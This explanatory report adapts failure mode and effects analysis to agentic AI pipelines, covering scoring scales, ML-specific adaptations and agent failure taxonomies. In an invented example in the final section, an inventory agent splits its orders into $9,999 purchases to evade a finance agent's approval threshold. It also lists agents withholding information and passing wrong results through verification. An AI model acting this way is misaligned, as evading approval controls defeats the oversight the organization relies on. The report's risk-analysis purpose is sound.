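# Failure mode and effects analysis for agentic AI pipelines

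## What is failure mode and effects analysis, and what is an agentic pipeline?

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for working out, before anything goes wrong, how a product or process could fail and which failures to deal with first. A team goes through the parts or steps one at a time. For each, it lists the failure modes, meaning the specific ways the part or step could fail to do what it should, and their likely effects. The team then scores each failure on how bad its effect would be, how often it would happen, and how likely it is to go unnoticed, and uses the scores to rank the failures.

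An agentic pipeline is a process in which AI agents carry out successive steps, such as reading an invoice, matching it to an order and preparing the payment. FMEA's ability to rank the failures of such a pipeline depends largely on whether its three scores are still meaningful when a language model does the work.

### Origins, and the two main kinds

The US military issued a written procedure for the method in 1949. By the early 1960s NASA's contractors were using versions of it, including on the Apollo program, and a version for civil aviation followed in 1967. Ford brought it into car making in the 1970s, after the trouble with its Pinto model. In 2001 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, began to require a proactive risk assessment of one high-risk procedure every year. The commission left the choice of method open, but Huq, Fraass and colleagues (2016) say in *The report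 of Task Group 100 of the AAPM* that it clearly expected FMEA. Task Group 100 (TG-100) of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) spent years adapting the method to radiotherapy.

A design FMEA has a row for each way a part of a product can fail. For example, if a rubber seal in an aircraft's brake system leaks, the left wheel does not brake and the aircraft drifts sideways on the runway. A process FMEA has a row for each way a step in a task can go wrong, such as a machinist fitting the wrong drill bit or a technician loading the wrong patient's scan.

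The two kinds differ in where their numbers can come from. Engineers have counted the failures of standard parts for decades. A US catalog from 1991, for example, divides relay failures into failing to trip (55%), tripping for no reason (26%) and short circuits (19%). No comparable data exist for most steps of a clinic's routine, and routines vary between clinics. Huq and colleagues had almost no measured data on how often steps fail or how often somebody notices, so they relied on expert opinion. An agentic pipeline is more like a clinic's routine than a relay, because it consists of steps that each organization arranges in its own way, and no catalog lists how those steps fail.

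### From process map to worksheet

The analysis starts with a map of the process. Huq and colleagues mapped one form of radiotherapy, in which the machine shapes the beam to fit the tumor, as 91 steps in 12 groups. They advise starting with a rough map and adding detail where it helps, because too little detail hides important steps and too much hides how the steps connect. They also recommend that the team include everyone who takes part in the process, with a facilitator from outside it.

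The team then lists each step's failure modes, with their causes and effects. AAPM's *TG100 Implementation Guide*, written for beginners, does this for one step, importing a patient's scans into the planning software. Somebody could import the wrong patient's scans or the wrong scan of the right patient, or the data could be corrupt. A wrong click in a list could bring up the wrong patient, and poor training or a misunderstanding between colleagues could lead somebody to choose the wrong scan. Any of the three failures could send radiation to the wrong place, though with corrupt data the clinic might only lose the images.

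Each combination of failure mode, cause and effect gets its own row, so worksheets grow quickly. *Enhancing safety*, an analysis of treatment with two radioactive cancer drugs, lists 117 failure modes over 22 steps and needs 172 rows for them. Separate rows are useful because the causes of one failure mode can differ enormously in importance, and a single row would hide those differences. In *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022) analyze an invented imaging process in which a machine learning model can give a faulty prediction. On their illustrative scores, out of a possible 1,000 points, a hardware fault as the cause gets 5, an unsuitable input 30, and a model that is not robust 240.

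The team next lists existing safeguards, meaning anything that prevents the failure or catches it before harm, and decides whether to count them when scoring. Huq and colleagues scored radiotherapy as if nobody carried out deliberate quality checks, arguing that existing checks may be misplaced or useless and that counting them would hide this. Their detection scores therefore reflect only what staff would notice in ordinary work. For example, staff will probably have trouble positioning the patient on the first day if the device that holds the patient still fits badly, but hardly anyone would notice an error in the machine's dose calibration during one patient's treatment. For a pipeline that relies heavily on checkers, the decision to count safeguards or not can reorder the whole list of failures, and a worksheet that doesn't state it is hard to interpret.

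### The scales and the risk priority number

The three scores run from 1 to 10, and 10 is always the bad end.

- The severity score (S) is for how bad the final effect would be if nobody caught the failure.
- The occurrence score (O) is for how often the failure happens from the cause in that row.
- The detection score (D) is for how likely the failure is to escape notice until it is too late. The name misleads beginners: a high D means poor detection.

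Many FMEA scales describe the ranks only in words such as "remote" or "frequent". The TG-100 scale ties O and D to percentages, so data can contradict a score. These are its published anchors, with the severity column paraphrased. Where a cell says "as" another rank, TG-100 gives one description for both.

| Score | O: how often the failure happens | S: effect | D: chance that the failure goes undetected |
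|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% (failure unlikely) | No effect | 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.02% | Inconvenience | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.05% (relatively few failures) | As 2 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.1% | Minor dose error; suboptimal plan or treatment | 1% |
| 5 | <0.2% | Limited toxicity, or too little dose to the tumor; an error in the dose, its distribution, its location or the treated volume | 2% |
| 6 | <0.5% (occasional failures) | As 5 | 5% |
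| 7 | <1% | Toxicity or underdosing that could be serious; errors as 5 | 10% |
| 8 | <2% (repeated failures) | As 7 | 15% |
| 9 | <5% | Toxicity or underdosing that could be very serious; the same kinds of error, but large enough to count as "very wrong" | 20% |
| 10 | >5% (failures inevitable) | Catastrophic; errors as 9 | >20% |

For O = 1, the text of the TG-100 report gives "less than 0.01%" while the table gives 0.01%, a difference that hardly matters in practice.

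The points on both scales are unevenly spaced. Each extra point of O roughly doubles the failure rate. On the D scale, moving from 1 to 2 multiplies the chance of a miss by twenty, while moving from 8 to 9 raises it by only a third. Both scales also stop distinguishing between rates at the top. A step that fails 6% of the time and one that fails 60% of the time both get O = 10, and a check that misses a quarter of all failures gets the same D score as no check at all. Radiotherapy rarely gets near those limits, but a language model doing a hard task easily can.

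The severity column is written for radiotherapy and needs new wording in any other field. A payments team might rate a late payment 2 and the loss of a customer's savings 10. It would also have to decide what the percentages in the O column measure, such as the share of pipeline runs or of single steps, and use that definition throughout.

The risk priority number (RPN) is the product of the three scores:

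RPN = S × O × D

The RPN runs from 1 to 1,000. People disagree about whether it makes sense to multiply ranks like these. The car industry's 2019 handbook replaced the RPN with an action priority, a rating of high, medium or low that the team looks up in a table.

### One row from a hospital

Before radiotherapy, the physician writes down any special instructions for the patient, for example because of a pacemaker or an allergy. Huq and colleagues scored the failure of that step as follows.

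| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Step | Specify special instructions (pacemaker, allergies, bladder and bowel preparation) |
| Failure mode | Instruction missing or wrong |
| Causes | No standard procedure; too few staff; inattention; poor communication; wrong or inadequate information |
| Effect | Injury not related to radiation |
| Safeguards counted | None |
| O | 5.3 |
| S | 8.8 |
| D | 6.5 |
| RPN | 306 |

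The scores have decimals because they are averages from nine people who scored separately. (The three averages multiply to 303; the 306 is the average of the nine people's own RPNs.) This row ranked ninth of 216. On the scoring scale, its scores mean that the instruction goes wrong for roughly 0.2% of patients and that 5% to 10% of those mistakes go undetected. One or two patients in every 10,000 would therefore be affected, with a possible injury near the top of the severity scale. Nobody had measured these figures, but a hospital that keeps good records could check them, which it could not do with the 306 alone.

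### Acting and rescoring

No standard rule sets how high an RPN must be before a team has to act. Huq and colleagues marked the top 20% to 25% of rows by RPN. They also marked every row with a severity of 8 or more, whatever its RPN, because even a failure that rarely happens and rarely escapes notice will eventually get through. *A Modular System for Treating Moving Anatomical Targets With Scanned Ion Beams* used a scale adapted from TG-100 and treated any RPN above 125 or any severity above 5 as high risk. Both rules flag the pacemaker row.

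Huq and colleagues rank remedies by strength, using a list adapted from medication safety. The strongest are forcing functions, which are interlocks and barriers that make the wrong action impossible. These are followed, in order, by automation, standard protocols and check-off forms, independent double checks, rules and policies, and training. The researchers consider training essential but do not expect it to stop every mistake, since well-trained people make mistakes too.

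After choosing a remedy, the team scores the row again. Suppose the pacemaker row has rounded scores of S = 9, O = 5 and D = 7, for an RPN of 315. The hospital changes its ordering software so that nobody can book the treatment until the physician has filled in the field for special instructions, and it adds a line to the checklist before the first scan. If the team judges that O falls to 3 and D to 5, the new RPN is 9 × 3 × 5 = 135. Severity stays at 9 because the changes don't make the injury any milder, so the row stays on the high-severity list. Until incident records come in, the new scores are as much a guess as the old ones. The changes may also have created new failure modes, such as a hurried physician typing "none" to get past the field, and these need rows too.

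### What an agent is

An agent is a language model in a software loop that chooses actions, calls tools and acts on the results. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a common form of the loop. The model receives a task and produces text that contains a plan and a next action, such as a database query. The surrounding software runs the query and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. The full record of outputs, tool calls and results in one run is called the trajectory.

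Reid and colleagues distinguish agents from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the order of the steps beforehand and the model only fills in some of them. The distinction matters because FMEA starts from a map of the process, which a workflow's fixed steps already provide. An agent may search twice in one run and not at all in the next for the same kind of task, so a team can map what each stage has to achieve ("find the matching order") but not the exact actions the agent will take.

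### What an agentic pipeline consists of

The invoice example shows the usual parts of an agentic pipeline. A supplier's invoice arrives by email. The model reads it together with the prompt, the company's standing instructions for this job. Retrieval software searches the company's files and gives the model passages that look relevant, perhaps including the original order. Memory adds notes from earlier runs, for instance that this supplier changed its bank account in March. The agent can use its tools to query the accounts database and draft a payment. It then passes its result to another agent, which schedules payments and usually has only the information in the handoff.

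The pipeline also includes checkers. One may be a validation rule, such as a test that the line items add up to the total, and another may be a second language model that reviews the draft. A clerk has to approve large payments. In FMEA terms, the checkers and the clerk are safeguards, but each can fail and needs its own rows. The order of strength from the hospital example also applies to software. A payment tool that rejects any sum above the order's value is a forcing function, while a prompt instruction not to overpay is closer to a policy.

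Larger pipelines vary in which agents direct others. Reid and colleagues describe one arrangement in which a central agent splits up the task and assigns the parts to specialized agents, which generally do not see the whole task. In another, each department runs its own agent, and the personnel, computing and finance agents have to coordinate when someone is hired.

### Why the same input can give different outputs

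A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every point it computes a score *z* for each possible next token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities, usually with the formula

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where *T*, the temperature, is a setting that the operator can often choose. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. Suppose the choice between two database searches comes down to one token, and the likelier search scores 2 points more than the other. At *T* = 1 the agent picks the less likely search in about 12 runs out of 100, and at *T* = 0.5 in about 2. The token it draws becomes part of what the model reads next, so one different draw early on can send the rest of the trajectory elsewhere. This is why, as Reid and colleagues note, an agent may take different actions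 under identical conditions. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the likeliest token always wins, removes the deliberate randomness. The database may still have changed between runs, and small rounding differences on the servers can still tip a close choice.

The worksheet therefore has to record the rate at which the agent misreads invoices, rather than a yes or no. That rate depends on the random draws and on the operational profile, which is the mix of inputs and conditions the pipeline meets in use. Suppose an agent misreads every invoice from one supplier with an odd layout, which sends 1.5% of the invoices, and also misreads 1.5% of all the other invoices by chance. Both failures get O = 8. Running an invoice five times and comparing the answers will usually reveal a chance misreading, because it differs from the other four answers, but it won't reveal the layout failure, because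 the agent makes the same mistake each time.

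## How has the method been adapted to machine learning?

An agent might misread every invoice with an unusual layout for several reasons. Its developers may have trained the model on too few such invoices, the accounts team may have placed it where nobody checks its readings, or the software may accept wrong totals. A small supplier that is paid late every month because of these errors might also say that the system treats small firms unfairly.

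FMEA requires analysts to define what they are analyzing. People who have adapted it to machine learning have variously analyzed the process that produces a model, the workflow that uses it, the output it gives, or the harm it does to people's rights and interests. That choice largely determines which failures the worksheet includes.

A separate line of research uses machine learning to do ordinary FMEA, for example by predicting risk priority numbers for a food supply chain. The review *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) calls this "ML-FMEA", but it has little to do with the ML FMEA described next, in which the machine learning is what might fail.

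### The training process

Several safety standards already call for some analysis of how developers make a model. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing the ML FMEA*, reviewed four of them:

- ISO 21448 covers road vehicles that can be dangerous even when nothing has broken. An annex describes the need to analyze the offline training of machine learning algorithms.
- UL 4600 covers autonomous products. It requires arguments that testing follows best practice for machine learning, and acceptable data for both training and testing.
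- ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers functional safety and AI. It lists FMEA "at the process level" among its methods, with little guidance on how to do it.
- ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles. It calls for analyses to ensure that developers apply engineering rigor and best practice when they build a model.

The researchers concluded that none of the four prescribes a specific technique. SAE International's general standard, *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2026), applies to any product, process or software, but a team that follows it still has to know how model training can go wrong.

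Schmitt and colleagues, most of whom work at the autonomous vehicle company Torc Robotics, filled the gap by applying process FMEA to model training, as a car maker applies it to a production line. Their analysis covers eleven steps: requesting, collecting, ingesting, validating and preprocessing data; training, tuning and analyzing the model; and deploying it, validating it and studying feedback from its use. The worksheet keeps the usual columns for severity, occurrence, detection and the RPN, but its rows are already filled in with failure modes, causes and known remedies for each step, so a development team can start from a checklist.

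In the preprocessing step, developers turn raw data into a form the model can learn from. The template gives insufficient preprocessing as the failure mode and derives three causes from guide words, which are short prompts for thinking of ways a step could go wrong.

| Guide word | Cause | Listed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Poor handling of missing values introduces bias | Standard procedures for cleaning data |
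| Incorrect | Wrong scaling distorts relationships in the data | Software that creates and evaluates input variables automatically |
| Too little | Poorly chosen input variables weaken the model | A record of every change made to the data |

The first remedy addresses its cause directly, but the other two fit less well. Software that creates input variables doesn't guarantee that they are on the right scale. A record of changes helps people find a mistake afterwards, which might justify a lower detection score, but it hardly makes the mistake less likely. A team that adopts the template should check whether each remedy would improve the score it is supposed to improve.

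The validation step, in which developers confirm that the model works on data it has not seen, can fail in four ways. The model may have fitted its training data too closely and do badly on new data, which testing on held-back data should reveal. The test data may not resemble real use, or the developers may have ignored real-world situations altogether. Testing in real conditions is the remedy for both. The test data may also derive from the training data, in which case the developers need an independently collected set.

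Most of these are failures of the check rather than the model, and they affect other rows of the worksheet. Suppose the developers of the invoice model set aside a tenth of their invoices for testing, but the whole collection lacks the odd layout. The model passes without being tested on that layout. Any row that received a low detection score because validation was expected to catch the failure now has a score that is too low.

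In an online discussion of the method's uses and limits, one of its developers gave an example of what the step-by-step approach adds (Torc, *ML FMEA Transcript*, 2025). When a model fails on the road, an analyst may simply write "improve the training data" as the remedy. But the data may have been fine, and the people who labeled it may have made the same mistake throughout, in which case more data labeled the same way would not help.

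They also explained that severity scores come down from the analysis of the whole vehicle, because someone who prepares images cannot know what would happen if the vehicle failed to detect a pedestrian at a given speed. Occurrence scores go from the individual steps up to the system.

The developers said that the 2025 paper was conceptual and that they were only beginning to apply the method to a real model. They also said that it does not replace a hazard analysis of the whole system, and that teams cannot use it to determine how rigorous their safeguards need to be. A safety assessor on the panel would have been unhappy to see anyone use it alone.

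After applying the method to autonomous vehicles and a humanoid robot, Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues addressed some of these gaps in *The ML FMEA in Action* (2026). They added a "Step Zero", in which the team defines the problem and carries out the system-level hazard analysis that the first version had left to others. They also added a step for constructing the ground truth (the answers developers treat as correct) or the reward signal (the score a model learns to increase by trial and error). The original eleven steps had no separate step for either, even though the method's developers had used labeling mistakes as their example of what it could find. A wrong reward signal could be worse than a few wrong labels, because training would teach the model to pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

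The 2026 paper also introduced severity, occurrence and detection criteria written for machine learning, because the traditional ones had proved ambiguous. For occurrence, a failure rate per part makes sense when a factory worker fits thousands of parts, but a developer may choose the scaling for a data set only once. If that choice is wrong, the rate could be one in one (the only time anybody did it), one in twenty (the share of the company's projects with that mistake) or 3% (the share of the model's predictions that it spoils). On the TG-100 scale, the first two rates get O = 10 and the third gets O = 9. If the mistake spoils only one prediction in 2,000, however, the third way of counting gives O = 3, and the RPN is 70% lower than with the first two.

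### The model as one step in a workflow

A hospital that buys a model usually cannot find out how it was trained, but it can analyze the workflow in which its staff use the model. The hypothetical imaging process mentioned earlier, in which a model that is not robust received an RPN of 240, is an example. Its journal version is *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2024). In such a workflow, a model might mark tumors in a scan, and physicians then interpret the result and decide on treatment. The worksheet has the same columns and scales as any other TG-100 analysis, and the model is one step with an input and an output.

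The 240 is the product of three judgments:

- **O = 3**, or about one case in 2,000. The clinic knows nothing about the model and has to assume that it is unreliable. The researchers nevertheless kept the score low because they expected no deliberate attacks and assumed that the model would get the kind of data it was made for.
- **S = 8**. The model might miss a tumor, and the patient might get the wrong treatment as a result.
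- **D = 10**. The wrong output may go unnoticed, and the first round of a TG-100 analysis does not count existing checks.

The occurrence score is the hardest to accept. The trade magazine Quality Digest advises makers of AI medical devices to base occurrence on validation data. A model with 94% accuracy then has a failure rate of about 6%, which gives an occurrence score of 10 and an RPN of 10 × 8 × 10 = 800.

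The two figures are not quite comparable, since trivial errors also lower accuracy. But of the worksheet's three causes for a faulty prediction, only the lack of robustness can cover a model that is occasionally wrong about an ordinary scan, and a rate of one case in 2,000 allows very few such errors.

The worksheet's occurrence scores are also inconsistent between steps. Taken at their scale values, the three causes of a faulty prediction add up to about 0.08% of cases. But Mercolli and colleagues score faulty AI output leading physicians to misread the data at O = 6, which means between 0.2% and 0.5%. Physicians cannot be misled by faulty output more often than the model produces it. The numbers are only illustrative, but in a real pipeline each step's occurrence score has to be consistent with the rate of faults passed on from earlier steps, and teams that score one row at a time can easily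 miss such a conflict.

To decide what to do about the RPN of 240, the researchers use a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a harmful outcome and works backward to the combinations of events that could cause it. In theirs, the model leads to a wrong prescription only if its output is wrong and the physicians fail to notice. The clinic can therefore focus on the physicians by training them, giving them enough time to read the scan or requiring two of them to sign off. In the second round, the team may count these measures and lower the detection score. Lowering it to D = 4 would give an RPN of 3 × 8 × 4 = 96, but a detection score of 4 on the TG-100 scale means the physicians overlook only about 1% of the model's errors.

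The clinic can also try to justify a low occurrence score by relying on the model's certification as a medical device, although the manufacturer's risk assessment is generally not public. A clinic with enough expertise can regularly run its own tests, using corrupted data, random data and adversarial examples (inputs with small changes designed to make the model fail). A clinic that can do neither should give the model high scores and focus on the other steps.

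Mercolli and colleagues conclude that a clinic can fit any model into its workflow, however unreliable, by adapting the steps around it. This is true in principle, but a model that is wrong often enough would need so much checking that the physicians might as well read the scans without it.

### The model's output

Other researchers have looked more closely at what a wrong output is. In 2019, Salay, Angus and Czarnecki applied FMEA to a classifier, a model that sorts its inputs into categories, with automated driving as their case study. Campean, Yildirim and colleagues (2024), in *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems with embedded AI*, started instead from the list of failure types in the car industry's 2019 handbook. It covers functions that are absent, partial, degraded over time, intermittent, unintended, excessive or delayed. These types describe a system's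 behavior rather than its components, so engineers can use the same list for a brake and a neural network.

The researchers tried the list on a cruise control that reads speed limit signs and adjusts the car's speed to match. Drivers of cars with such systems have complained that the system missed signs or braked suddenly and hard after detecting a wrong low limit. The sign reader outputs the speed limit and the distance to the point where it starts to apply. The distance is continuous, so it can be too large, which is an "excessive" function. The speed limit is one of a fixed set of values, so it is either right or wrong. For outputs of this kind, the researchers dropped "excessive" and "degraded" and classified a wrong value as "partial function".

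The label "partial function" covers mistakes that can differ in severity. A car that reads an 80 speed limit sign as 30 brakes hard in fast traffic, while one that reads a 30 sign as 80 may speed past a school. The team therefore has to record both the actual value and the value the system read, and score the two mistakes in separate rows.

Campean and colleagues also added a failure type that the handbook lacks, the early function, such as a correct speed limit announced too soon. Engineers could already classify this as "unintended", but Campean and colleagues wanted a separate type to prompt engineers to consider it and to stop different teams from classifying the same event differently. The researchers kept the handbook's rule that a wrong input counts as a failure of the previous function. If the camera delivers a bad image, the failure belongs in the camera's rows, not the sign reader's.

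The case study ends with an unscored list of failure modes. It improves how teams look for failures to enter in the worksheet, but anyone who wants to rank those failures still has to find the scores.

### Social and ethical harm

A model can work as its developers intended and still discriminate against people or expose their personal data. Raji and co-authors included FMEA in a 2020 framework for internal audits, in which a company checks its own AI system for ethical problems before releasing it. In 2022, Li and Chignell published FMEA-AI, a version for assessing fairness. Vyhmeister and Castane (2024) say in *TAI-PRM* that earlier attempts to apply FMEA to trustworthy AI had limited success because each dealt with only one requirement, such as fairness. They developed their framework for manufacturing in a European project with five academic and seven industrial partners.

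TAI-PRM keeps the three scores and their product but defines failure much more broadly. Its eleven families of failure modes are robustness, safety, transparency, accountability, social well-being, environmental well-being, human oversight, privacy, data governance, bias and users' values. Its library lists more than 130 failure modes, each with a family, a definition, an example and a "driver", the kind of cause that triggers it. The driver can be physical, such as a dirty lens, or lie in the data, the algorithm, the user interface or the attitudes of the people involved. In one example, the training images for a system that recognizes people don't show the accessories that can make a person hard to recognize. This is a safety problem as well as an ethical one in a factory where people work next to robots.

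The framework also makes the RPN at which a company has to act depend on the system's risk category under the European Union's AI Act.

| AI Act category | Tolerate | Treat | Terminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | 1–800 | 801–1,000 | – |
| Limited risk | 1–400 | 401–1,000 | – |
| High risk | 1–200 | 201–800 | 801–1,000 |
| Unacceptable risk | – | – | 1–1,000 |

A company would have to treat a failure with an RPN of 240 in a high-risk system but could tolerate it in a limited-risk one. It makes sense to be stricter where a system can do more damage, but these limits are generous. To exceed 800, a failure needs a 9 or 10 on all three scales, with at least one 10. Even in a high-risk system, a catastrophic failure that nobody would notice (S = 10, D = 10) is tolerable if O is 2 or lower. Huq and colleagues' rule for radiotherapy would mark this failure, as it does every row with a severity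 of 8 or more. Vyhmeister and Castane do suggest tracking the share of failures whose severity is above a limit set by management, and they describe the ranges as a starting point that companies can change.

Occurrence is hard to score for some of the new families. An auditor can estimate the share of applicants that a biased hiring model wrongly rejects. But one of the framework's examples is a company with no policy for deleting old personal records. A team could give this O = 10 because the policy is always missing, or it could score how often the missing policy leads to a leak, which may be very rare. Unless the team chooses one of these, it cannot compare the RPN of a privacy failure with that of a faulty sensor.

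### What is missing for systems that act

Mercolli and colleagues deliberately kept their model from acting on the patient. They say the method would stay the same if the model did act, but that severity and detection scores would be high and the clinic would have to lower them. That would be hard, because their main reason for lowering the detection score was that a physician reads the output before anything happens. Without the physician, the clinic would need another check that works before the treatment starts.

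The cruise control acts without asking anybody, but it controls only the car's speed, and its designers know every speed limit it could read. The invoice agent can choose from many more actions. It could read an invoice perfectly and then pay it twice. Each payment would look correct on its own, so only somebody who knew what the agent had done before could see the failure.

The ML FMEA covers steps that most companies using agents never see, because another company trained the model. These companies control the prompt, the agent's memory, its access to tools and how it hands over work, none of which is among the ML FMEA's eleven steps. For the deployment step, Schmitt and colleagues advise developers not to let a model keep learning while in use, since it could then behave in ways that nobody has tested. But an agent with a memory can change its behavior from one run to the next without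 further training, so a company could follow this advice and still have an agent that behaves differently from the one it tested.

TAI-PRM comes closer to dealing with such changes because it lists eight occasions for a new analysis, including a new function, a new data source, a changed interface and a new context of use. The list is meant for changes that people make to a system, but an agent may encounter a new data source in the middle of a task, when there is no time to meet and rescore the worksheet.

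Robot and vehicle makers have run into similar difficulties. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) reports on a panel of engineers who want to keep failure mode assessment but extend it to systems that depend on data, behave probabilistically and perform differently over time. The panel considered it impossible to list every situation in advance, and recommended combining several kinds of evidence and protection, including simulation, monitoring during use, fallback strategies and clear operating limits. Operating limits are useful for agents too, because they do not depend on someone having anticipated the specific failure. If the payment software rejects daily totals above €5,000 without a clerk's approval, it limits the loss from a double payment even if the worksheet does not list that failure.

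## What are the failure modes of an agentic pipeline?

Nobody can draw up a complete list of an agent's failures, because an agent can write any text and use its tools in any order. A valve, by contrast, can stick open, stick closed or leak, and those three failures cover most of what can go wrong with it. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) looked for kinds of failure in 5,001 real sessions with coding agents. A model described the main failure in each session that had gone wrong, and software grouped similar descriptions. At most 1,033 sessions had failed, yet the grouping produced 538 categories, with fewer than two sessions in each on average. On the same data, the researchers' statistical method needed about 3,000 sessions before it could put the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session below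 10%.

The number of categories depends on how finely the software groups the descriptions. Neither a single category called "mistake" nor a separate category for every session would be useful. An analyst has to decide how specific the failure modes should be and which part of the pipeline they should describe.

The instructions that Li and colleagues gave to the labeling model contain a test for the first decision. Two incidents belong to the same failure mode if one specific mechanism would detect or prevent both. Advice such as "be more careful" doesn't count as a mechanism. In the invoice pipeline, a search for earlier payments with the same invoice number would stop a double payment but not a payment to the wrong supplier, so these are two modes. The test also separates chance misreadings from misreadings caused by an odd layout, because comparing repeated runs would reveal only the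 chance ones. A worksheet would list those as two causes of one failure mode, but it would still give each its own row, so the test is a good guide to when a team should add a row.

### Levels of description

A team can describe the failures of the invoice pipeline at five levels.

| Level | Example | What it makes visible | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | The retrieval software returns the wrong order | Which part to repair | Failures in which every part works as designed |
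| Handoff | The invoice agent passes on an amount without its currency | Information that gets lost or changes meaning between steps | Mistakes made before the handoff |
| Tool call | The agent drafts a payment to an old bank account | The last point at which software can block the action | Why the agent made the call |
| Trajectory | The agent loses track and drafts the same payment twice | Repeated, missing or badly ordered steps | Failures that span several runs |
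| Whole pipeline | The supplier gets its money late | The harm, and so the severity | The cause and the remedy |

Engineers know component-level analysis from design FMEA, but in an agentic pipeline it is hard to tell which component caused a failure. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) tests software that tries to identify the agent and step responsible from the record of a failed multi-agent run. In one setting, the software identified the right agent in 52% to 69% of cases and the right step in only 23% to 38%. A team can still list possible component failures in advance, but it cannot check its occurrence scores unless it can assign real failures to the right rows of the FMEA worksheet.

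A pipeline can fail even when no component is at fault. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a company whose scheduled job rebuilt a search index with a new embedding model, which is software that turns text into numbers so that a program can compare meanings. Users' questions still went through the old embedding model, so they no longer matched the documents. The search returned irrelevant documents, and the language model wrote fluent answers from them for nine days, until a user complained. A worksheet with one row for the index and one for the language model could easily miss this mismatch, which a row for the handoff between the questions and the index would be more likely to catch.

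Failure modes are easiest to list for tool calls. An agent can write anything, but it can act only through its tools, and each tool, like a valve, can fail in a limited number of ways. A payment can go to the wrong account, be for the wrong amount, or happen twice, too early or not at all. A team can list these failures without knowing the agent's reasoning, and can often block them in software. This works less well for a pipeline that gives advice, because the text itself can cause harm.

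No single level of analysis is enough, so a reasonable worksheet has rows for the steps and the handoffs between them, for every tool call that changes something outside the pipeline, and for a few ways a whole trajectory can go wrong. Outcomes of the whole pipeline, such as late payments, belong in the effects column.

### MAST, a list from recorded runs

The best-known published list of failure modes, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), applies to whole trajectories. Cemri, Pan and colleagues developed it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) from 150 trajectories, with the help of six expert annotators. They tested the definitions by measuring agreement between annotators, and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then applied the list to 1,642 trajectories from seven multi-agent frameworks.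 Its labels agreed with the human ones at a kappa of 0.77.

| Group | Failure mode | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeying the task specification | An agent breaks a requirement of the task | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | An agent does another agent's job | 1.5% |
| | Step repetition | An agent redoes finished work | 15.7% |
| | Loss of conversation history | Recent messages drop out of the model's input | 2.8% |
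| | Unaware of termination conditions | An agent doesn't recognize when to stop | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Conversation reset | A dialogue starts over for no reason | 2.2% |
| | Failing to ask for clarification | An agent guesses at something unclear | 6.8% |
| | Task derailment | The work drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Information withholding | An agent doesn't pass on something important | 0.85% |
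| | Ignoring another agent's input | An agent disregards what it receives | 1.9% |
| | Mismatch of reasoning and action | An agent does something other than what it reasoned | 13.2% |
| Task verification (23.5%) | Premature termination | The run ends before the task is done | 6.2% |
| | No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result properly | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect verification | A check passes a wrong result | 9.1% |

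These shares add up to 100%. They show what fraction of failures each mode accounts for, not how often it occurs per run, so using them as occurrence scores would be a mistake. For example, step repetition could account for 15.7% of the failures in a pipeline that almost never fails.

Step repetition may not be a failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents that investigate faults and found high rates of step repetition in both successful runs (71% with Gemini 3 Flash) and failed runs (59%). Repeating a step can be a normal part of exploring a problem. In a payment pipeline, the analyst needs to know which step the agent repeated, because repeating a payment, unlike repeating a search, does harm.

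The labels also depend partly on who applies them. *MAESTRO* (2026) had three additional models judge the same results under the same definitions, and they sometimes disagreed about the exact type of failure. Some failures have no clear place in the list. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces three bad forecasts by groups of agents. Two fit MAST well, but in the third the agents sought consensus and settled on a midpoint, which matches no single entry.

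### Six ways that agents fail together

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute list six failure modes for groups of agents that one organization configures and controls. They based the list on existing research and illustrated it with invented cases, so it doesn't show how often each failure occurs.

- Cascading reliability failures. An agent can be excellent at a hard task and fail at an easy one, and the next agent usually accepts its output without question. In the example, a forecasting agent misreads 10.5K units in a chart as 105K. Other agents then order materials, schedule overtime and book trucks for ten times the real demand.
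- Communication failures between agents. A message is ambiguous or incomplete, and the receiving agent fills the gap with a guess. An agent that manages a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger. A communications agent takes this to mean repaired and tells the public to use power normally, which overloads the substation.
- Monoculture collapse. Agents that run on the same or similar models share blind spots. Five fraud-detection agents with one base model all miss the same new scheme, and their agreement looks like strong evidence that nothing is wrong.
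- Conformity bias. Agents tend to agree with each other, so an early mistake gains support as each one endorses it. In monoculture collapse the agents would fail even if they never communicated, whereas here the communication causes the problem.
- Deficient theory of mind. An agent doesn't take into account what other agents know or are about to do. After a forecast of surging demand for old game consoles, one agent orders large stocks while another raises the price by 250%, and the consoles don't sell.
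- Mixed motive dynamics. Each agent pursues its own target at the organization's expense. An inventory agent wants full shelves and a finance agent wants little money tied up in stock. When the finance agent requires approval for orders above $10,000, the inventory agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999.

Reid and colleagues think a lone agent is exposed only to the first of these. A pipeline in which a central agent assigns the work is highly exposed to cascades, communication failures and monoculture, and less so to the other three. The invoice pipeline fits this pattern. If the same model writes and reviews the draft payment, monoculture is an obvious concern, because the model may misread the odd layout the same way both times.

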